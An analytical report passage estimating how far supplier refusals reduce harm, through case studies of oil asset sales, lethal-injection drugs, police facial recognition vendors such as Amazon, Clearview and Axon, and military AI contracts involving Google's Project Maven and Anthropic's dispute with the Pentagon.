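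Commitments may not be kept, so the study also followed three sales to see what happened afterward. At the Umuechem field in Nigeria, Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni had done almost no routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas) since 2013. After they sold it to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas in January 2021, flaring settled at around 4.1 million cubic feet a week. In Texas, Percussion Petroleum bought wells that already flared heavily under Oasis Petroleum, and their flaring stayed about the same while the rate in the surrounding basin fell by 38 percent. The third buyer, Slant Operating, acquired 859 inactive wells from Apache. At its usual pace, it would need more than 120 years to seal them, and unsealed wells can leak methane.

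Malek and colleagues say the three deals are not representative, and they picked them from deals they already considered risky. Two larger studies give a better idea of how typical the three deals are.

One study covers oil blocks in North and West Africa whose operators had joined a World Bank initiative to end routine flaring. It matched ownership records with satellite readings of flares, according to ECGI's *Do Corporate Climate Pledges Actually Clean Up Oil Operations in Africa?* Over three years, flaring fell by 41 percent on the blocks the companies kept and rose by nearly 167 percent on those they sold to companies outside the initiative, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time*. If the sellers would have made the same 41 percent cut on the blocks they sold, those blocks ended up with about 4.5 times the flaring they would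 otherwise have had (2.67 divided by 0.59). That is a rough upper guess at k, since companies may have sold the blocks that were hardest to clean up, and the new owners may have pumped more oil.

But the companies sold only 8 percent of their holdings. If all the blocks had flared equally at first and every sale had gone to a company outside the initiative, total flaring would still have fallen by about 24 percent, compared with 41 percent with no sales. So each sale could have done a lot of harm without the sales together cancelling the gains elsewhere.

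The other study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four US states between 1992 and 2023. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than similar wells that had not changed hands, though sold and unsold wells had about the same output, according to a 2026 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be sealed.

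Armitage and colleagues consider two explanations. Small firms may run old wells more cheaply and so have more reason to keep them open. Or large firms may be selling wells to avoid the cost of sealing them, which is typically $20,000 to $180,000 per well, and a small buyer can go bankrupt before it pays. If the second explanation is right, k would be high even if the buyer's engineers were just as good. However, low-value wells change hands most, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the wells rather than between their owners.

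### Drugs for executions

Drug makers refused to supply US state prison departments with drugs for lethal injection, but they did not leave a market. The Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015) recounts the early history.

Most states had carried out executions with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic with a single American maker, Hospira. The company suspended production in 2009 and planned to resume it in Italy, but campaigners pressured both Hospira and the Italian government, and in January 2011 Hospira abandoned the drug. By then Oklahoma had already used another sedative, pentobarbital, in an execution. Other states followed as their stocks ran out, and all 43 executions in 2012 reportedly used it. As a group, the states took about two years at most to make this first replacement, which was almost complete.

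Pentobarbital's Danish maker, Lundbeck, also objected, and in mid-2011 it set up a distribution system that screened out prisons. This time the states' responses varied. Texas and several others bought the drug from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, and many states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Florida switched to midazolam, a weaker sedative, in October 2013, and Oklahoma and others did the same.

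Midazolam is the clearest sign of a harmful replacement. In Oklahoma in April 2014, Clayton Lockett moved and spoke after officials had declared him unconscious, and died 43 minutes after the execution began. State investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line. That July, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona. In *Glossip*, prisoners argued that midazolam could not reliably keep a person unconscious while the later drugs took effect. The Court ruled against them 5–4, finding that they had not proved a substantial risk of severe pain.

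Some states went without the drugs for much longer. South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and September 2024, and its officials said they could not get the drugs. It resumed after passing a secrecy law in 2023. Alabama used nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

The Death Penalty Information Center recorded 52 executions nationwide in 2009, 20 in 2016 and 25 in 2024. There were more than 40 in 2025. Drug shortages probably account for some of the fall, since several states had prisoners awaiting execution and no means of executing them. But the count had already dropped from 98 in 1999, before the shortages, and juries were passing far fewer death sentences. Texas, which kept its supply, is a poor control for South Carolina because its courts and politics also differ. The refusals delayed executions in some states, perhaps by a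 decade, but nobody can say with much confidence how many they prevented.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how badly the buyer wants the product. Smokers who bought on impulse cut down when the display disappeared, while daily smokers went to another shop. State prison departments changed execution drugs, then suppliers, then the law. A police force or defence ministry that has decided to use AI is more like a prison department than an occasional smoker. But some use within these organizations may be casual. An officer who runs a search only because the tool is on the screen might not bother if it were gone, even if the force could easily buy another.

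The share of supply that leaves a market also matters for AI. In Operation Choke Point, a few banks could not cut off their clients' credit, but banks that had provided most of the coal industry's debt finance could reduce it. Few companies compete at the frontier of general-purpose AI, so a joint refusal by several of them could have an effect like that of the coal lenders, whereas a refusal by one seems closer to Operation Choke Point. Facial recognition has many suppliers, so it resembles the cigarette market.

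Coal finance is a less useful guide to how easily an AI buyer can switch. A new lender has to investigate a mining company before risking its money, and money lent to one borrower is not available to another. Both obstacles are smaller for software. Coal plants were also ageing and faced cleaner competitors, so an owner short of credit could close one a little early, whereas demand for AI is growing and the substitutes improve every few months. I therefore expect r to be higher for most AI products than for coal, though the exact coal figure is uncertain.

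The oil sales need the most care as a comparison because an oil company hands over the field itself, whereas an AI vendor that turns a customer away keeps its model, so the customer has to find or build another one. The closest AI equivalents are a vendor that sells its facial recognition business to another firm and a developer that stops distributing an open-weight model. But the reason k was high does carry over to AI. The buyers were often smaller, disclosed less and had less to lose if something went wrong. An AI supplier with no public reputation and few assets would have similarly little reason to restrain its customers, even if its product were technically as good.

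A researcher studying execution drugs could also easily measure the wrong thing. Hospira's exit ended the use of sodium thiopental in American executions within a few years, so a researcher who counted only that drug would have found an r of zero, even though states had switched to other drugs and eventually to gas and firing squads. Counting a police force's or an army's licences for one vendor's AI could lead to the same mistake. The relevant count is of the searches, arrests or strikes that the AI was supporting, whether another product, an in-house system or an older method now supports them.

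## Case records: facial recognition for police

Three large American companies stopped offering facial recognition to police within four days in June 2020, but only Amazon is known to have had police customers. IBM announced its decision in a letter to Congress on June 8. Amazon announced a one-year pause on June 10, after civil rights groups and some of its investors had urged it to stop selling to law enforcement (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft promised on June 11 not to sell the technology to police.

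The business news site Quartz expected Amazon's pause to have the largest immediate effect, because Amazon sold its Rekognition service directly to several law enforcement agencies, while Microsoft gave up only future sales and IBM's market was small. But Amazon was not a major police supplier either. In CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face*, Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the three companies innovators but "not very significant players in the product market." Gartner had counted more than 80 facial recognition vendors worldwide in 2019.

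It is unclear how many agencies lost access to Rekognition. Press coverage often mentioned Orlando, Florida, but the city's contract had lapsed by June 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Fortune also reported that the city said it might renew it or try other software.

### What Amazon's pause covers

Amazon's announcement referred to "police use" of its technology without qualification, but the pause in its terms of service is limited to criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that an archived copy of the terms from June 24, 2020 does not mention the pause, but a copy from two days later does.

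In May 2021 Amazon told Reuters that it was extending the pause until further notice (Dastin, 2021). The pause was still in force in May 2026, when Amazon's cloud division last updated its terms. Under those terms, police departments may not use Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, but they may use it to look for missing persons.

Some critics expected Amazon to end its pause quickly. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies ethics in AI, told Quartz in 2020 that in a year Amazon would answer critics by saying it followed existing regulations. Amazon has kept the pause for six years without the national rules it had asked for.

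The narrow wording still allows a good deal of law enforcement work. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department inventory of AI projects. The FBI planned to use it to find nudity, weapons and explosives in lawfully acquired images. Amazon replied that this did not breach the pause, because many of Rekognition's functions do not involve comparing faces. Computer Weekly asked whether the pause applied to federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions, but Amazon's answer settled neither question. Amazon's terms require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to publish a description of their use of facial recognition, so the company evidently expects some of that work to continue.

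Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has made a more serious allegation in a British employment case. According to case documents described in Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, UK police ran Rekognition against millions of mugshots in their national database. The trade publication had not verified the documents, and Amazon denied breaking its promise. If Forrest is right, some of the police use that Amazon seemed to have ended never stopped.

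### The customer that did not switch

The best record of a buyer's response comes from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had tried Rekognition in 2017. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported that deputies used it as many as 20 times a day, based on emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reported that more than 150 officers made over 1,000 searches in one year, an average of about three a day. Police credited the system with dozens of arrests.

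The Washington County Sheriff's Office ended the programme on June 10, 2020, the day Amazon announced its pause. The office acknowledged in a statement that it "could solicit another facial recognition provider" but concluded that stopping best matched the community's values. It cited concerns from residents and from Amazon, possible racial bias, and the lack of state or federal regulation. The statement remains on the office's website, and no later contract with another vendor is known. Deputies could still ask another agency to run a search.

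The office did not switch to another seller, though it could easily have found one. Police in Gresham, also in the Portland area, had bought similar technology from a different company in April 2018. Amazon's exit may have mattered mainly because it forced the sheriff to decide whether a new contract was worth defending in public during that summer's protests. Keeping the old contract would have required no new decision.

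The replacement rate r appears to be zero for this one buyer, but it is harder to say how much of the change Amazon caused. If the protests would have made the sheriff end the programme anyway, the counterfactual harm H was about to disappear, and Amazon's pause prevented little. The timing suggests that the pause at least brought the decision forward.

One customer is also too few to estimate r. If Amazon had five police customers of equal size and the other four switched vendors, r would be 0.8. Washington County was probably more likely than most to stop, because it had presented itself as a model of responsible use and received years of national attention. A department whose residents did not know it used Rekognition would have felt less pressure to stop.

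### Whether Clearview filled the gap

Most of the established police suppliers stayed in the market. NEC of Japan and Cognitec of Germany told CNN or announced publicly that they would keep working with US police, as did the smaller firms Ayonix and iOmniscient. Ayonix had 60 to 70 police contracts worldwide. Police could also buy NEC's algorithms through companies such as DataWorks Plus of South Carolina, which builds other firms' software into systems for law enforcement. Ingelbrecht thought these companies would find it harder to leave than Amazon or Microsoft had, because facial recognition was "their bread and butter."

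Critics of the withdrawals most often point to Clearview AI, a New York start-up that had copied more than 3 billion photographs from social media and other websites without permission. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software searches that collection for the same face. Clearview grew after the three larger companies withdrew in June 2020, but it had begun spreading through American police forces well before then.

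The best evidence comes from BuzzFeed News, which obtained data from an unnamed source on Clearview searches made between 2018 and February 2020. According to the data, which Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed, employees of 1,803 public agencies ran almost 340,000 searches. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the software, 210 denied it, and most did not respond. The denials are weak evidence, because another 69 organizations first denied any use and later discovered it. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, for example, insisted that his officers could not sign up on their own, but then found that some had.

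Clearview spread by offering free trials directly to individual officers. It told them to "run wild" with the software and hoped they would persuade their departments to pay. It was already taking advantage of weak oversight and did not need a larger rival to leave the market first.

Clearview's growth appears to have slowed after June 2020, which suggests that the withdrawals did not send it many buyers. It had 2,400 active law enforcement accounts that month, some of them free trials, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. By March 2021, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, claimed that 3,100 agencies had used the product. Taken at face value, these counts imply growth of about 150 a month between February and June 2020 and about 80 a month over the next nine months.

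This comparison is rough because one figure counts active accounts and the other counts agencies that have ever used the software. Clearview also began to require a superior's approval for free trials after March 2020, which may have slowed sign-ups. But Amazon's customers could not have accounted for much of the growth. Even if Amazon had lost 20 police customers and all of them had gone to Clearview, they would have made up only 3 percent of the roughly 700 that Clearview added. Washington County also ran relatively few searches, at 1,000 a year, while members of the New York Police Department had run more than 11,000 on Clearview by February 2020.

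Clearview's revenue was modest for a company said to have taken over the market other vendors left. Biometric Update reported that it had about $16 million in annual recurring revenue in 2024 and was not yet profitable. That would average about $5,000 per agency across 3,100 agencies, many of which had probably never paid. Clearview had signed contracts with many local police departments but had struggled for the previous four years to win federal agencies as customers.

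Clearview AI's larger federal contracts came later. Employees of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had already run more than 8,000 Clearview searches before BuzzFeed News first reported on them in early 2020, so the $224,000 contract ICE signed that August may not have been a consequence of the withdrawals, though it followed soon after them. Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, signed a one-year, $225,000 contract in February 2026, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. Its employees had run nearly 7,500 searches by early 2020 without a contract.

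BISI also describes a $10 million deal between Clearview and ICE in 2025, which is large compared with Clearview's earlier revenue. By then the Trump administration had made immigration enforcement a priority, and Clearview had replaced Ton-That with two chief executives who had strong Republican ties and wanted more federal business, as The Record's *Clearview AI* reported. Those changes explain the deal better than the pause Amazon announced five years earlier.

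Federal records are too incomplete to rule out some switching between vendors, as GAO's audit showed, and agencies can still start using facial recognition before the paperwork is filed. In September 2026, Biometric Update reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had used Clearview for months before posting a procurement notice for facial recognition.

Clearview was already selling to police before Amazon withdrew in 2020, and Amazon left much less business behind than people assume when they say Clearview filled the gap. Clearview's success shows that a less restrained seller can thrive alongside careful ones. This helps predict what would happen if a major police supplier such as NEC left, but it does not show that the 2020 withdrawals led many buyers to switch sellers.

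### How the replacements compare

The harm ratio k depends on which seller a former Amazon customer chose and on the type of harm. Switching to NEC could well have reduced mistaken matches. Its algorithm was among the most accurate in NIST's tests, and one version showed no detectable demographic bias, according to CNN. Microsoft had also finished near the top in many categories in 2018. IBM, like Amazon, had never submitted an algorithm to NIST.

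The evidence on Rekognition's errors came largely from its critics. In 2018 the ACLU found that the service matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mugshots, a result that Amazon disputed. Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, but Washington County, its best-known police customer, applied no minimum. A comparison of vendors' written policies would therefore make Amazon look more careful than it was in practice.

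A good algorithm did not prevent serious mistakes. In 2020 the ACLU filed a complaint against Detroit police over what it called the country's first known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. The state police system in that case used two algorithms, one from NEC. Officers can search with a poor photograph or treat a possible match as proof, and changing the vendor does not necessarily change those habits.

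Clearview's accuracy was harder to judge. The company told police that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups," but an ACLU lawyer said it had never substantiated this. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, tested the software with photographs of two people he knew and got no useful results. The tool would be less likely to lead to mistaken arrests in his town, but only because it had failed to find anyone.

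A clearer difference between Clearview and Rekognition is whose faces they search. Rekognition compares faces in images that the customer supplies, and under AWS's terms the customer owns the resulting face data. Clearview supplies the photographs itself, and its collection has grown from 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 70 billion. A person who has never been arrested can therefore appear in its results because a friend once posted a picture. Older police systems also included people who weren't suspects. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown Law found that nearly half of American adults were already in a police facial recognition database, partly because police had access to driver's licence photographs.

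Clearview's early controls were also very weak. From summer 2019 to February 2020, any officer could sign up, and the company encouraged new users to try the software on friends and family. It later added an administrator to monitor each agency's use and required users to enter a case number before searching. Other sellers set their own limits. Cognitec, for example, told CNN that it no longer offered software for identifying suspects in the field, though its website still listed the product.

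No study has measured harm per search for each vendor, so any single figure for k would be a guess. A plausible value is somewhat below 1 for a department that moved from Rekognition to an accurate mugshot system, and well above 1 for one that moved to Clearview, at least for people who worry about mass surveillance.

The mix of replacements can matter as much as their number. Suppose Amazon's exit ends 100 Rekognition searches and police run 60 of them on other systems instead, a replacement rate of 0.6. Suppose also that a Rekognition search does 1 unit of harm, an NEC search 0.8 and a Clearview search 3. If 45 searches go to NEC and 15 to Clearview, the replacements do 36 + 45 = 81 units of harm, and total harm falls by 19 percent. If the same 60 searches split evenly, they do 24 + 90 = 114 units, and total harm rises by 14 percent.

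### Imitation and law

The companies with the most police business did not join IBM, Amazon and Microsoft in withdrawing. Several executives at the remaining vendors told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. Companies may have encouraged one another to withdraw, but only those that could give up police sales at little cost did so. Microsoft later also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition, but this restricted only its own products.

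The withdrawals had a better chance of influencing legislators. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had studied bias in the technology with Joy Buolamwini, told Quartz that the three companies heavily influenced the debate over regulation and that their choices could affect the smaller firms that did more police business. She also warned that if the three companies lobbied against strict rules, a company like Clearview would be free to do as it liked.

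At least a dozen facial recognition bills were already before Congress in June 2020, when Democrats introduced another. It would have barred federal agencies from using the technology and made it much harder for state and local police to use it. None of these bills became the national law that Amazon and Microsoft had called for.

States and cities did more, but much of their action came too early for the withdrawals to have caused it. San Francisco had already banned city use of facial recognition, and in December 2019 Alameda became the fourth California city to do so. Washington State's law, which Microsoft supported, also preceded Microsoft's pledge. A state senator who worked for Microsoft had written the law, and legislators in four other states had taken up bills that copied parts of it word for word. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown Law thought large companies wanted to head off a ban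 with rules they could work around. If he was right, Microsoft's influence on the law could have increased harm even while its refusal to sell reduced it.

Boston banned city use of facial recognition later in June 2020, after the companies' announcements but also during the protests. In November, questions from BuzzFeed News about nearly 475 Clearview searches by Los Angeles police officers prompted their department to ban commercial facial recognition. By late 2025, several states and dozens of cities had tried to restrict police use, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The Trump administration, meanwhile, was trying to discourage states from regulating AI.

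Some restrictions did not fully stop police from using facial recognition. Alameda officers went on using Clearview after the city's ban. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) notes that New Orleans restored police use in 2022 after a rise in homicides. Police in cities with bans have also asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Replacement can therefore offset part of a ban's effect, as it can when a vendor leaves, though a department that has to ask a neighbour will probably search less often than one with its own account.

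Lawsuits and foreign regulators directly limited Clearview, the less careful seller, which a withdrawal by Amazon could not do. The ACLU sued Clearview in May 2020 under an Illinois law on biometric data, before any of the three companies had withdrawn. Rulings in various countries eventually left American law enforcement as its main market, according to Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market*.

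The three withdrawals in June 2020 may still have had indirect effects. The announcements made the technology's flaws front-page news, and Washington County's sheriff cited Amazon's concerns when he ended his programme. But there is no clear link between the withdrawals and any particular law, and the strongest legal limits on Clearview had other origins.

### Axon and body cameras

Axon Enterprise, which developed the Taser, had far more control over its market. It is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. In 2019 its AI ethics board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on those cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it off.

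Axon's pause lasted about six years, and its main competitor, Motorola Solutions, did not take its place. Motorola told the Associated Press that it could build facial recognition into body cameras but had "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification." It attributed this to its own ethical principles, so it may not have been imitating Axon. When police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with Axon in December 2025, they described themselves as the first department to use body cameras with facial recognition, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*.

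For this use, r was apparently close to zero for six years. Axon's control of the cameras helps explain why. Axon does not make a face-matching model, and a police force could have bought one from dozens of other firms. But the force would also have needed the model to work with its cameras and stored footage, and replacing those would have been expensive. Ottawa's police, for example, have a $27.2 million contract for Axon cameras that runs until 2031. If one maker of face-matching software had refused, it would have mattered much less, because Axon could have chosen another.

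Axon may also have been holding back a product that few departments were ready to buy. Facial recognition worked less well on live video than on posed photographs, and scanning faces in public was unpopular across the political spectrum. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, says the technology has since become much more accurate. If poor accuracy would have kept the feature off the market for four of the six years anyway, Axon's pause delayed it by only two.

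Counting body cameras also leaves out other ways police search for faces. The Edmonton Police Service already had an NEC system for comparing images with mugshots in criminal investigations. Biometric Update reported that Ottawa's police took steps towards buying facial recognition from the French company Idemia, separately from their Axon cameras. London police have used street cameras to scan passing crowds, and British forces made 1,300 arrests with live facial recognition in two years. Axon's pause kept facial recognition off the cameras officers wear, but it did not stop police from using the technology elsewhere.

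Axon's safeguards weakened during the pause. Eight members of its ethics board, including the former chair Barry Friedman, resigned in 2022 over a plan for a drone armed with a Taser. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was now moving ahead with facial recognition without enough public debate or independent testing, and he wanted it to publish the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy. A single dominant seller can keep a capability off the market for years and then bring it back without anyone else's approval.

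The Edmonton trial involved about 50 officers and ran only in daylight. Police compared faces with a watch list of 6,341 people they had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or escape risk, and with a second list of 724 people with serious criminal warrants. Whenever an officer switched the camera to active recording, the system checked everyone within about 13 feet against the lists. Officers on the street received no alerts. Trained reviewers checked possible matches later, and police said they would delete images that did not match.

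This design limited the immediate risk, because an officer could not stop someone because of a false alert. Biometric Update described the trial as a test of the equipment rather than of how officers would use it. The design let police learn how often the software suggested the wrong person in winter light, but not whether alerts would make officers safer or lead them to treat innocent people as dangerous.

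A "critical fault" left police without face matching for a week during the technical test, and they asked to extend the test by three weeks, into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The supplier was Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose software police in Essex, England, had also used. Essex police had temporarily stopped their deployments after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

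Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that Edmonton police had started the trial without her approval. The force replied that it only had to submit a privacy assessment, which reached her office on the day it announced the trial. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that she was still reviewing the project in April 2026, and that the documents included wording that could allow police to share sensitive data. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, calling it probably the riskiest police algorithm programme she had seen in Canada.

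The civilian commission that oversees Edmonton's police had raised no objection, and its chair said the force would report on the trial before acting further. As of that April, neither the police nor Axon had announced a wider rollout. Smith describes the trial as field research rather than a product launch, but he has said Axon will use the results in future evaluations, including in the United States. Motorola has not ruled out offering the feature either. If Axon starts selling it, Motorola could lose camera contracts by not offering it.

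## Case records: military and intelligence AI

Armies and intelligence agencies have fewer AI suppliers to choose from than police forces do, partly because a model must pass a long security review before it can run on classified networks. A defence ministry can also do more than a police department to a supplier that refuses it, as the US Department of War did in 2026.

### Google and Project Maven

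The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied AI that helped identify objects in it. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, as Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). In June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, but it kept working on the project until the contract expired in March 2019.

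Palantir, a data analysis company, stepped in shortly after Google withdrew from Maven and has been the project's main industry partner ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Google's part had been small. The Intercept reported in 2018, based on leaked emails, that Google's sales staff expected revenue from this kind of work to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the resulting software, Maven Smart System, become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the system and a companion program.

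These sums are the most the department may spend, and they cover much more than labelled drone video, so they do not mean that Palantir replaced Google's work a hundred times over. Maven Smart System puts satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals on one map, ranks the weapons available for each target and lets the user order the strike. The replacement rate r was probably close to 1 for the task Google gave up, and most of what came later was new demand.

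No public evidence shows that Google's exit left a gap. The company gave about nine months' notice, which is a long time for a buyer to find another supplier of object-recognition software. Any months lost at the start had probably stopped mattering by 2026, though they could still have mattered if they had pushed back everything that followed. Palantir says the number of Maven Smart System users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS put it at roughly 80,000 in 2026. At that pace, a programme that started three months late would have 29 percent fewer users at any later date, or about 57,000 instead of 80,000. But Palantir's claim covers only recent years, and some of the system's newer tools depend on large language models that nobody had in 2018.

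People also disagree about whether a delay would have been good. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. A supporter could argue that better information helps commanders avoid hitting civilians, while a critic could reply that nobody can properly check targets at a rate of one every minute and a half.

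The harm ratio k is even harder to estimate than r. A less skilled supplier might mislabel more vehicles or people, but the Pentagon does not publish error rates by supplier. Google's exit in 2018 may also have removed an obstacle to connecting the labels to weapons. Google had said its work was for non-offensive uses, so if it had stayed and held to that, the Pentagon would have needed another company for the weapons work. But Google might equally have agreed to each small step towards it. With so little evidence, k = 1 is a reasonable guess for the video labelling, and there is no good guess for the rest.

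### How Google came back

After Maven, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It returned to part of the military market in December 2022, when it, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the pledge from its website. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose."

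The pledge was the main indirect effect of the 2018 exit and lasted between six and seven years. It kept one very capable developer out of weapons work while the technology was fairly weak, but ended before the models became good enough to matter much to an army.

Nearly 600 Google employees, and later about a thousand, signed an open letter against the 2026 deal, but this time management did not give way. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made staff harder to organize. Layoffs had also weakened them. The successful 2018 protest may have made later ones less likely to succeed.

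### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic willingly worked with the military. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic became the first frontier lab with a model there. Claude then provided the language-model features of Maven Smart System, which made Anthropic a supplier to the project Google had left. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

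Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

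In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons without people, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) noted that the Pentagon can already gather records ranging from social media posts to concealed carry permits. A language model could read all of them together.

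A senior Pentagon official objected in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that there was a large grey area around both limits, and that the department could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Whatever one thinks of the two limits, this practical concern is reasonable for a military buyer, because commanders cannot rely on a tool in their plans if they do not know whether it will work.

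At a meeting on February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. His point matches the theoretical prediction that a vendor has little influence over a buyer that can easily replace it. He then threatened that if Anthropic did not agree by February 27, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its product. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because invoking the act would treat the product as essential.

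Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic therefore did not leave this market. It refused two uses, asked to go on supplying the others, and sued to get back in when the government removed it. Talks continued after the ban, and the department at one point told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close." The counterfactual here differs from Google's in 2018. Google could have stayed by renewing a contract, whereas Anthropic would have had to sign the department's terms, because the department had ruled out the old ones.

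### What the other vendors signed

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use within hours of Hegseth's order. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and it said its deal protected them. In the excerpts it published as *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it accepted "all lawful purposes" and listed exceptions.

OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a ban that applied even where law and policy allowed such use. The difference matters because the department can change its own policy without consulting OpenAI. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit such weapons, and a later secretary could loosen it.

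The first version of OpenAI's deal relied mostly on existing law to limit surveillance. After a public backlash, the company amended it so that the department may not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the department buys. Purchased data is the main legal gap. Experts told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy records from data brokers and analyze them with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The amended clause is, on paper, fairly close to what Anthropic had asked for, though the word "intentionally" is open to dispute. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, where it runs its own safety filters, rather than handing over copies.

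Google accepted less protection in April. Under its agreement, its technology "is not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts say this puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Nolan that if a safeguard in the model stops the government from doing something lawful, Google must remove it. He found no such language in OpenAI's contract, although less of that contract is public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

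Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "all lawful use," and by early May Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. A buyer with several suppliers can take each job to the one with the loosest contract. Suppose OpenAI's surveillance clause would block 60 percent of the surveillance work that Anthropic refused. If OpenAI were the only replacement, r could not exceed 0.4. But if Google's model can do the same work without the clause, r can return to 1. OpenAI's better terms would then keep OpenAI out of the blocked work without protecting the people under surveillance.

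### Hours to sign, months to switch

The contract with OpenAI came within hours, but moving the work took more than six months. Claude was running inside systems the military was using in a war. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

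On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, citing the later appeals ruling). The deadline was therefore September 2. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified use had moved off Anthropic's products. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

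The department has not published what the switch cost. Michael, quoted by CSIS, said that classified systems take a lot of work to integrate and that he could not simply turn on other models. The department had depended on one AI vendor for this work, and he promised that it never would again. Contractors had to switch as well. McNamee reported that some defence technology companies dropped Claude soon after the ban, while the military kept using it until a replacement was ready.

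That last point affects the delay formula in the first section, because a delay reduces harm only if use stops while the buyer looks for another seller. Here the buyer kept the old product running until the new one worked, so the six-month delay did not reduce harm from the work Claude was already doing. Amodei's promise of a smooth handover also helped avoid a gap in use.

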